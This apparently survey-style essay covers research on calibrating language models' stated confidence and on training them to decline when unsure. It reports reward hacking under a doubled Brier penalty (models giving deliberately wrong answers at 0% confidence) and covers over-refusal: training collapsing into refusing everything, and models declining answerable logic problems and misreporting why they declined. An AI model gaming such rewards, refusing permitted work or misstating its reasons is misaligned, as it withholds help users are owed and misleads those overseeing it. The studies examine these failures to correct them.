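|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 100% or 0% | 0.000 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| Imitator that cannot check, copying her certainty | 100% or 0% | 0.204 | 0 | 0.414 |
| Imitator that cannot check, always giving the average | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Imitator that can check half, copying her certainty | 100% or 0% | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.214 |
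| Imitator that can check half, certain only about those | 98% or 0% if checked, 70% if not | 0 | 0.098 | 0.112 |

A reviewer that always writes "70%" is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the proofs it reviews are sound, even if it can't tell a sound proof from a flawed one. Calibration removes the false assurance, so the reviews won't mislead an editor, but they also won't help the editor decide which proofs to publish.

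The last two rows show how calibration can help a model that has some ability. An imitator that checks half of the proofs but always sounds certain scores slightly worse than the reviewer that never reads anything. If it sounded certain only about the proofs it had checked, its score would improve to 0.112. It would have to check more proofs to get near the researcher's 0.015.

### Why predicting text well is not enough

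A language model's ordinary training already rewards accurate probabilities, so one might expect the model to be calibrated from the start. The imitator that cannot check proofs gives "sound" a probability of 71.5%, which is right because the researcher writes it that often.

However, this is a probability about what she will write. Suppose she had ended each approval with "98% certain", as her record would justify. A perfect predictor of her reviews would write "98% certain" in 71.5% of its own reviews, but only about 70% of the proofs it approved would be sound. The model has learned to copy the percentage along with the rest of the text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, also argues that models learn how people talk about confidence, but not how often that confidence proves justified.

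The two kinds of probability can agree when the answer is a single letter, because a developer can read the model's probability for that letter directly. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, note that these probabilities can be well calibrated. Training on human feedback tends to worsen their calibration on multiple-choice questions, though a simple rescaling corrects this. The confidence a model states in writing can also be better calibrated than its probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite a 2023 study by Tian and others that found this in models trained on human feedback. Since good calibration in one kind doesn't guarantee it in the other, developers who want readers to rely on the written number have to train that number.

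### From short answers to long ones

The simplest way to match a model's stated confidence to its knowledge is to train it on how often it is right. Damani and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target. The same approach would teach an imitator that cannot check proofs to write "70%" when its answers are right 70% of the time.

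A single confidence number can cover a short answer but not a page of text, which makes many claims. Band and colleagues therefore define calibration by its effect on readers. A model is *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text can give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. For instance, doctors who read a model's case reports should be able to assign probabilities to diagnoses that match how often those diagnoses are right.

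Researchers trained Llama 2 7B to match its stated confidence to its knowledge in two steps. First, they had the model write many paragraphs in response to the same request, and a second model summarized these in one paragraph, turning the frequency of each claim into an expression of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% another, the summary would express high confidence in the first and mention the second as a possibility. They then fine-tuned Llama on the summaries.

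This step could help the proof-checking imitator. If it wrote a thousand reviews of one manuscript, about 715 would approve the proof. A summary of them would put roughly 70% confidence in the proof, so the doubt that was previously spread over many reviews would now appear in a single one. But the reviews can agree and still be wrong, and a model that always made the same mistake would learn to state it confidently.

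The second step addresses this by using correct answers. A "reader" model received the paragraph and a related trivia question, then assigned a probability to each possible answer. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer. A confident mistake therefore receives a very low reward, because it leads the reader to assign the correct answer a probability near zero.

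Band and colleagues tested the calibration-trained model with crowd workers and with a language model simulating a reader. They told both to ignore what they already knew about the answers. Compared with forecasts based on answers from versions of Llama fine-tuned for factual accuracy, readers' forecasts were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. With a simulated reader, forecasts were about as well calibrated as those based on GPT-4's answers, although GPT-4 knew far more.

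The researchers also checked whether the model had learned only its average accuracy. If it stated that same confidence for every claim, it would get a perfect calibration score, but its confidence would be useless for telling right claims from wrong ones. Plots of confidence against accuracy ruled this out, because the model used a wide range of confidence levels and was right more often when it expressed more confidence.

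In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. A fact-checking model rated each sentence against reference material, and the reward was higher when the confidence score was close to that rating. Using Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they report that the method was better calibrated than earlier methods and about twenty times as fast as methods that compare many samples. The confidence reward does not penalize a false sentence that has a low score, so false sentences may remain in the text. The scores don't protect a reader who skips them or copies a sentence without its score.

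### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

Damani and colleagues built confidence into the reinforcement learning that developers use to improve reasoning. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, called *RLCR*, has the model state a probability q that its answer is correct, and subtracts the Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

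The reward counts a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect answer as 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model does best by stating p as its confidence, which earns an average reward of p². The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its actual probability of being correct.

An imitator that cannot check proofs would earn an average of 0.49 by always writing "sound, 70%", compared with 0.40 for always writing "sound, 100%" and only 0.17 for copying the researcher's verdicts with full certainty. RLCR would turn it into the reviewer that gives every proof a 70% chance of being sound. It would still approve every flawed proof, as it would under an ordinary reward for correct verdicts, but each review would now include the 30% chance that the approval is wrong.

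Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers varied whether these included both, one or neither of the two needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. The last column gives another measure of resolution, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

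| Training reward | Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Similar | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% |
| Correctness | Similar | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Similar | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% |
| None | Six other sets | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Correctness | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Six other sets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

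After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. RLCR improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and it also improved resolution, which means the model was not simply repeating its average accuracy. The training questions suited the method, though, because the model could detect whether the paragraphs contained the information it needed. The imitator has no comparable cue for whether a proof would pass the researcher's check.

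Part of the improvement came from having the model discuss its uncertainty before it stated a number. Without this discussion, the RLCR model's calibration error on similar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. But the reward evidently mattered far more than the request for discussion, since the same request reduced the error of the model trained only on correctness from 0.37 to just 0.34.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. It reports that a pre-trained model already contains a signal about which answers are doubtful, and that calibration training makes the model's stated confidence reflect this signal more clearly. After training, the model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers. If this explanation is right, calibration training would do little for a model without such a signal.

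### How a calibration reward can backfire

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do learn this trick. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs, and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty:

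| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the third row, the model gave up mainly on difficult questions. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer with a probability p of being right scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model did better by abandoning questions that it had, say, a 40% chance of answering correctly. Sometimes it wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the single penalty, an honest attempt scores p² on average, which is never negative, so giving up has no advantage.

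Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, without encouraging wrong answers. In most of their tests, models' errors shifted in the intended direction. A journal that considers a wrongly approved proof worse than an unnecessary second review could choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

### Better averages, with little improvement in telling answers apart

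Later work suggests that RLCR's improvement in resolution depends on the model it starts from. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. Calibration error fell, but the model became no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. After training, its confidence followed the difficulty of the questions only weakly. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, while its average confidence was 9.7% lower.

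They traced this to the confidence models express before training. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers usually had one of a few high values. A model that almost never writes "30%" gets almost no chance to learn from rewards when "30%" would be right, so it moves between a few high values until its average confidence matches its accuracy.

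Wang and colleagues therefore added a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own score (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the answers to a question were correct, the correct ones got a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. They then used equal numbers of examples for each target to cover the whole range of confidence. The model learned reasoning only from the correct answers, but confidence from all of them. With this added stage, five calibration training methods produced lower calibration error and better separation of right from wrong answers across 16 tests, with similar accuracy.

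Other recent methods change how the model estimates its confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains confidence separately from reasoning, and reports better calibration in two model families with competitive accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the model without having it write a number, and reports better calibration than methods that use written numbers. The exception was on programming tasks, where RLCR matched its calibration error but lost some accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number but also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

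### Does calibration carry over to new subjects?

A model trained to be calibrated on trivia will be used for medicine, law and mathematics, so its calibration on new subjects matters most. On average, the results are mostly encouraging. Band and colleagues trained their model only on trivia, but when it wrote about biomedical questions or produced biographies of 500 people, it was still better calibrated than the versions tuned for factual accuracy. In its biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it expressed 75% confidence about teams he had worked for and said it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. The biographies were also more accurate. The researchers attribute this partly to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

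Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. Calibration error was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with a reward for correctness only. With RLCR, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the correctness-only reward. An additional stage of fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.18 but also cut accuracy on these subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers stress that calibration error on new subjects was often still high, and that the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers.

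How well calibration transfers also depends on the new subject. *CALIBER* (2026), which has models state their confidence before and after reasoning, found that calibration learned on mathematics improved calibration on science questions and trivia, but it treats the obscure questions in SimpleQA as a much harder case. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may also transfer poorly to specialized fields, where readers are least able to judge the answer themselves.

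Some researchers train a separate program to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that one such program was also useful for models it wasn't trained with, but less consistently the more RLCR had changed them. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics, and concludes that models probably don't have a single internal confidence signal that works for all three.

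A model that was overconfident on a new subject could improve its calibration there just by becoming less confident about everything. RLCR did more than this in the tests above, since the trained model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones. But good calibration on trivia gives little reason to expect that a model will report low confidence when it has failed to follow a proof. Developers would have to test it on proofs whose soundness they had checked independently.

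### What a second expert answer can reveal

All the reward-based training above requires someone who knows the correct answers. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that uses a second expert answer instead. The method is meant to solve a problem that ordinary calibration leaves open. A model may give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it has learned that the coin is heavily biased but not in which direction. Its forecasts are calibrated in both cases, but only in the second does it lack information that an expert could have.

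The same ambiguity affects language models, because experts can answer a question in many ways. A model may give a particular sentence a low probability because it doesn't know the answer, or because there are many other good ways to phrase it. Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if it also estimates correctly how far its probabilities are likely to be from the expert's. Their method has three steps:

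1. Collect two independent expert answers to each question.
2. Train the model to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer.
3. When the trained model gives an answer of its own, present that answer to it as if it were the first expert's, and see how much more probable the model considers the same answer from the second.

They compare this to letting a student copy from a neighbor during an exam. A student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking. If seeing one expert's answer greatly improves the model's prediction of another's, the model must have been missing something that both experts knew. The measure is

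V = p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y when it has seen only question x, and p(y | y, x) is the probability it assigns to y after also seeing y as the first expert's answer.

Suppose that each proof in the training data has two reviews, from researchers who independently did the same check and always get the same result. The imitator that cannot check proofs gives "sound" a probability of 0.715. Once it sees one review that says "sound", it can be certain that the other does too:

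V = 0.715 × (1 − 0.715) ≈ 0.20

Now suppose that the researchers ignored the proofs and picked their verdicts at random, writing "sound" 71.5% of the time. The first review would then say nothing about the second:

V = 0.715 × (0.715 − 0.715) = 0

The imitator gives "sound" the same probability in both cases, but V shows whether the researchers know something it doesn't. An imitator that could follow the proof would also have a V of 0, because it would predict the right verdict before seeing either review.

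Real researchers fall between these extremes. If a second review agreed with a first approval 90% of the time, V would be about 0.13. The imitator's total uncertainty about the verdict is 0.715 × 0.285, or about 0.20, so the remaining 0.07 would come from the researchers' inconsistency. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) gives the same division as an equation, in which total uncertainty equals noise in the answers plus the model's lack of knowledge.

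A related measure, p(y | x) / p(y | y, x), can help decide which answers to use. For an approval from the imitator that cannot check, the measure is 0.715 when the experts' verdicts are fixed. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model predicts pairs in a calibrated way, the chance that it gives an answer no expert would give is at most 1 minus this measure, or 28.5% here. A developer who wanted that chance below 5% could withhold all of the imitator's guesses.

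### The conditions that pairs have to meet

The method works only if both answers reflect the same hidden information. If the authors corrected the proof between the two reviews, or if the second reviewer never did the check, the first verdict would be a poor predictor of the second. V would then be too low, making the imitator seem to know more than it does. The two answers must also be independent given that information. A second reviewer who copied the first would make V too high, even if the first had chosen at random.

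Another limitation is that V compares the model with the experts, not with the truth. If both researchers overlook the same flaw, their reviews will agree and V won't reveal it. Developers would also have to collect pairs of accounts deliberately, because most text comes with only one author's account of what that author knew. A journal that asks two referees to check each proof independently would be a natural source.

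Johnson and colleagues tested the method in three settings. The first used small photographs, each labeled by more than fifty people. A model had to predict how people would label a picture and estimate its own error. The two versions trained on pairs made better estimates than five other methods, with errors of 0.018 and 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the best of the others. Their advantage grew when the researchers scrambled part of each picture and added more categories.

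In the second test, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number" or "Sure, that's six". It saw early digits more often than later ones in training. When it was asked about digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned, its confidence was 0.25 for "Sure, that's six" and appropriately higher, at 0.53, for the vaguer "That's an even number". Selecting answers by this confidence measure gave similar or fewer false statements than the other methods tested. The measure occasionally exceeded 1, which can't happen if the model predicts pairs in a calibrated way.

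The third test is closest to the imitator's situation. Experts crossed a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. They could always see the patch, but the model could see it only half the time. The demonstrations came in pairs, with the patch in the same place in both. An ordinary imitator would cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. The model trained on pairs instead rejected every path over the ice and went around the lake, but it still took the shortcut when it could see the patch.

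It could do this because going around was one of the paths it had learned. In the poisoned-doors example, the expert never tries the lock, so the method could help an imitator detect that it was guessing but would not show it the better option. Johnson and colleagues describe the lake test as a proof of concept, and their largest model had 85 million parameters, far smaller than a commercial assistant. They are optimistic that the method will work when developers fine-tune large models, but they did not test this.

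## Can a model be trained to decline when it does not know?

Instead of stating a probability, a model that is unsure can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that makes declining worthwhile whenever a model's confidence is below a chosen threshold, *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns an average of

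p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty for an error is 1 point if t is 0.5 and 9 points if t is 0.9. For t = 0.75, the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

Suppose a journal scores its proof reviewers with t = 0.75. The researcher is right 97.9% of the time when she writes "sound", so that verdict earns her about 0.92 points on average. The imitator that cannot check proofs is right only 70% of the time, so the same verdict loses it 0.2 points on average and it should decline. If t were 0.5, the verdict would earn the imitator 0.4 points on average and it should keep answering. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrongly approved proof would do.

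An imitator that can check half of the proofs has more to gain from declining selectively. With t = 0.75, it averages 0.14 points per review if it copies the researcher's mix of verdicts on the proofs it can't check, and 0.47 if it declines to review them. Under this rule, the imitator only has to recognize when its chance of being right is below the threshold, whereas the Brier score requires it to state a number.

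Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in their instructions, as some school examinations state their penalty for wrong answers. A single model could then do best at every threshold by answering less often as the penalty rises. They call this *behavioral calibration*, which testers could check by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at different thresholds. They also want established tests to adopt the rule, because one more test of hallucination would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

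### Teaching refusal by example

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the simplest training method, *R-Tuning*. Developers first find the questions that a model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to answer those questions with "I don't know."

*R-Tuning* (2023) reports that models trained this way were much more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than ordinary models were on all questions. But any model that skips hard questions will look better in that comparison, so the number of correct answers it gives up also matters. In the relabeling experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the model avoided about five errors for each correct answer it lost, which is worthwhile unless errors do very little harm. It still got more than a fifth of all questions wrong, so with t = 0.75 it would average −0.31 points per question, worse than declining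 everything.

The labels also describe what one model could answer at one time. If the model later learns some of the missing facts, it may still decline to give them. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) cites earlier findings that this kind of training can leave a model either too cautious or too ready to answer. It proposes basing the labels on the model's internal beliefs instead.

### Rewarding refusal

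Developers can also use reinforcement learning to score refusals above wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.5 if a correct answer earns 1 point. In its experiments, a reward that treated refusals and errors alike soon drove refusals to nearly zero, while the new reward kept them at a meaningful level.

*TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and others that lets the user set the threshold, t. Declining earns 2t − 1 points. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores higher than declining only when p is greater than t. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale.

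Training may fail to produce the right behavior even when the reward favors it. *KARL* reports that fixed rewards for declining can push a model into refusing far too often early in training, and that it may never recover. The training method has the model try each question several times and compares each attempt's score with the average for that question. If the attempts are a mix of errors and refusals, with no correct answers, the refusals score above average. The method also adjusts for how widely the scores vary, so within such a group the push towards refusal is equally strong whether an error loses 1 point or 9. Once the model declines every question, it produces no correct answers for the training to reward.

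*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead varies the reward by question. It first estimates p, the chance that the model will answer a given training question correctly. During training, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and a refusal 1 − p, with a further adjustment if the model refuses too often or too rarely. Without that adjustment, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when p is above one half. The imitator that cannot check proofs would therefore learn to approve all of them, since "sound" is right 70% of the time. A journal that wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 75% likely to be right would need to raise the reward for refusal.

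*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that moderate rewards for declining worked particularly well in larger models.

### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on a collection with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog after a vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The models recognized nearly all of the questions in one set about things nobody knows as unanswerable, but almost none of the unanswerable questions in a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

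Training models to reason made them worse at declining. In two reasoning models, abstention was on average 24% lower than in the models they were built from. It also fell on mathematics problems from which researchers had removed necessary information, and the reasoning models often invented what was missing. Their reasoning included doubts that their final answers left out. Giving one of them more time to reason made it more accurate but no better at declining, and sometimes worse.

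The researchers suspect that rewards for correct answers taught the models to give definite answers. Results from another model, Tülu 3, support this. Its abstention generally improved during fine-tuning and preference training, then worsened after reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. A prompt describing when to decline helped both reasoning and ordinary models, so they could have been declining more often.

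These tests show whether a model notices that a question has no definite answer. A model could learn to notice that a question leaves out a weight without being able to tell which facts it has learned. The imitator's problem is different because each proof is either sound or flawed, and the researcher can usually tell which.

### Questions that an expert could answer

*AA-Omniscience* comes closer to that problem. It tests models on 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and instructs them to answer only if they are confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or got partly right.

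In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the same test with a score of 44.

An October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The table compares two of the three highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Most of the percentages are calculated from the published scores, accuracy rates and hallucination rates, so they are approximate.

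| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the test, but Gemini 4 Carbon made far fewer errors. Without a penalty for errors, Claude would score higher. With a 3-point penalty for each error, the same answers would score about 45 for Gemini and about 2 for Claude. Both models might answer differently if the instructions stated that penalty.

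High accuracy has hidden a lot of guessing before. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a score of only 20, which means it answered about 37% of the questions wrong. A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can get one by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, however little it knows. The lowest rate in September was 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

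A model with tools can look for the answer instead of declining. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. With search, the model cited far fewer nonexistent sources, but it still often cited real sources for claims they did not support.

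### Signals of knowing inside a model

To decline only the questions it cannot answer, a model must have some way to distinguish them from those it can. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found features that indicate whether the model recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Strengthening these features could make the model refuse questions about people it recognized, or invent facts about people it did not.

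The researchers had trained this tool on the model as it was before chat training, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training had apparently connected the words "I don't know" to a signal the model already had. A model may therefore copy the wording of a refusal from people while its own internal state determines when to use it.

Other work suggests that models have relevant signals they don't always express. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but still fail to say so. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a *probe* (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) with a separate category for statements the model has no knowledge about.

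However, a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago. The association helps it answer where he studied, but can also lead it to write that he was born there.

The researchers asked two small models 12,293 factual questions. They sorted the errors into two kinds by blocking each model's access to the name in the question and measuring how much its prediction changed. A large change meant the error depended on something the model had learned about the name, as with Obama and Chicago, while a small change meant the model was producing a plausible answer with little connection to the person.

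For Llama 3 8B, existing methods of detecting errors worked well when the model had little relevant information to draw on. They rated these errors as more suspicious than correct answers 86% to 93% of the time. For errors based on a learned association, they did so 48% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's internal states during these errors were much like those during correct answers.

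Cheang and colleagues then trained models to decline questions on which they would make one kind of error, while still giving their correct answers. The models learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to errors without a strong association, but only 33% of those that led to errors with one. Errors with a strong association made up 16% of Llama's errors and were more common for famous subjects. Internal signals can therefore show that a model is recalling something, but not that what it recalls is true. An imitator might likewise recognize a standard argument in a proof but miss that it is misapplied.

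### Separating knowledge from manner

A model could still be copying people's manner when it refuses, if it declines whenever a request resembles those that people declined. To find out, researchers would have to vary the model's knowledge and the style of the questions one at a time.

For the first part, researchers could teach two copies of a model different halves of a set of invented facts, then ask both copies about all the facts in the same words. For the second part, they would ask each copy the same questions in different styles, such as a beginner's and an expert's, or with "cannot verify" listed as an option.

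| What changes | If refusals follow knowledge | If refusals are a copied manner |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has learned the fact | Refusals change | Refusals stay the same |
| How the question is worded | Refusals stay the same | Refusals change |

*PhantomBench* (2026) offers some support for using invented material. It found that a model's behavior on concepts that don't exist reliably predicted its behavior on rare real ones.

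*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) kept each question fixed and added evidence to the prompt step by step, so that a model should decline at first and answer once it had enough. A model trained with R-Tuning-style refusals often declined correctly at the start but did not reliably begin answering when the evidence was sufficient. It seems to have learned to refuse the question rather than to respond to the lack of evidence. A model trained on the whole sequence declined 93.4% of the time before it had enough evidence and switched correctly to answering in 80.7% of cases.

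So a model's refusals can track the available information, but whether they do depends on the training. The study varied the evidence in the prompt, not the facts the model had learned. The relabeling experiment by Kang and colleagues came closer to varying stored knowledge, since it compared refusals on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The closest study to the second part is *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, by Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025). They gave three recent models logic problems whose answers were all true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Using a random word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word it chose as "a placeholder for uncertainty". On ordinary multiple-choice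 questions, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. The researchers conclude that the models were biased rather than unable to answer, but guessing would have been right half of the time. Declining was the better choice if a model should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right, but a mistake if the threshold is 50%. The prompt did not give a threshold.

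Still, the models had the same knowledge with and without the extra option, so their tendency to decline can't have depended on knowledge alone. Their explanations were also unreliable. Every problem had an answer, but when asked whether they had declined because of their own limitations or because the problem had no answer, the models gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time.

None of these studies runs both parts of the test on the same model and questions. Together, they suggest that refusals can draw on real signals of familiarity or missing evidence, but that the wording of a request can also trigger them.

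### Refusals in the wrong places

An editor will notice an unneeded refusal and can send the proof to someone else. If an imitator declines most of the proofs it could have checked, it makes few mistakes but saves the journal little work. A box marked "unable to verify" on the reviewing form might alone cause some of these refusals.

Confident errors on unfamiliar tasks are harder to notice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to decline questions they can't answer in one subject often fail to do so in others, and that later fine-tuning can weaken this ability. A developer who trained the imitator to decline trivia questions would need to test it separately on proofs, and repeat the tests after each further round of training.

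The training also needs cases where someone can determine whether declining was right. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) points out that reinforcement-learning studies of abstention have mostly used tasks with missing premises or checkable answers. Whether a proof is sound has a definite answer, but a reviewer may also have to judge whether the result is important, which has no answer key.

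False beliefs that a model shows no sign of doubting are the hardest to deal with. Suppose the imitator that can check half of 1,000 proofs declines 450 of the other 500, but wrongly believes it has followed the remaining 50 and approves them. About 15 of those 50 will be flawed, in addition to the seven or eight flawed proofs that pass its real checks. False beliefs about a tenth of the proofs it can't check have tripled the number of flawed proofs it approves.

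Raising the penalty from 3 points to 9 would not help if the imitator is 98% confident in these approvals, which is above the new threshold of 90%. Training would penalize the wrong approvals, but the imitator can learn from the penalty only if it can detect a difference between these proofs and those it has followed.

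## Can a language model's assertion give its hearer knowledge, as testimony does?

*Testimony* is telling someone something so that they can come to know it on the teller's word. Philosophers use the term for everyday statements as well as evidence in court. People know their own dates of birth through testimony, and an editor who accepts the researcher's review can come to know that a proof is sound. A model can send the editor the same words. Whether the editor can learn from them in the same way depends on what testimony requires of speakers and hearers. Philosophers disagreed about those requirements long before chatbots existed.

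An assertion can be true without giving its hearer knowledge. If the editor believes the imitator that cannot check proofs, and the proof happens to be sound, the editor has a true belief. Few philosophers would call it knowledge, because this imitator is as likely to approve a flawed proof as a sound one. The researcher, by contrast, is 20 times as likely to approve a sound proof as a flawed one.

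A third reviewer, the *reliable imitator*, raises the harder question. It checks the proof exactly as well as the researcher does, but it has no beliefs about the proof or anything else. Whether any real model fits this description is disputed, but the case separates reliability from belief, which usually go together in people.

### What a hearer needs

*Reductionists* hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker. They "reduce" testimony to other sources of knowledge, such as observation, memory and inference. *Anti-reductionists* hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have a *defeater*, a reason for doubt such as evidence that the speaker is lying.

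Reductionists argue that speakers often lie or make mistakes, so a hearer who believes them without reason to trust them is gullible. Anti-reductionists reply that children learn from their parents before they can judge whom to trust, and that even adults can confirm very little without relying on someone else's word. A reductionist can answer that adults have spent years learning which speakers tend to be right about which subjects, so they have more independent evidence than they realize.

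Models pose no special difficulty for a reductionist, because the editor needs the kinds of evidence Goldman listed, above all a good track record, whether the reviewer is a person or a program. Anti-reductionists have to decide whether their presumption covers programs. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", partly because no speaker takes responsibility for what it writes. If the presumption depends on speakers taking responsibility, it excludes even the reliable imitator, though it might include that imitator if it depends only on such statements usually being true.

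An editor might also mistake an imitator's review of a proof for a colleague's. An anti-reductionist could say that the editor is justified in believing the review. But if the imitator had guessed, the editor still wouldn't know that the proof was sound, and learning how the imitator reached its verdict would give the editor a defeater for that belief.

### Does the speaker have to know?

On the *transmission view*, testimony passes on knowledge that the speaker already has. If the researcher approves a proof after skimming it, she doesn't know that it is sound, so the editor can't come to know it from her. Supporters compare testimony with memory, which can preserve knowledge but not create it.

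The philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenged this view with the case of a schoolteacher who believes in creationism because of her religious faith. The teacher recognizes that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks she should not impose her faith on her pupils, so she teaches them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, and knowledge is usually thought to require belief, so she doesn't know it. Yet her pupils seem to learn it from her. Lackey concludes that a speaker's statements have to be reliable, but the speaker need not know or believe them. She also requires the hearer to have some positive reasons for accepting what the speaker says.

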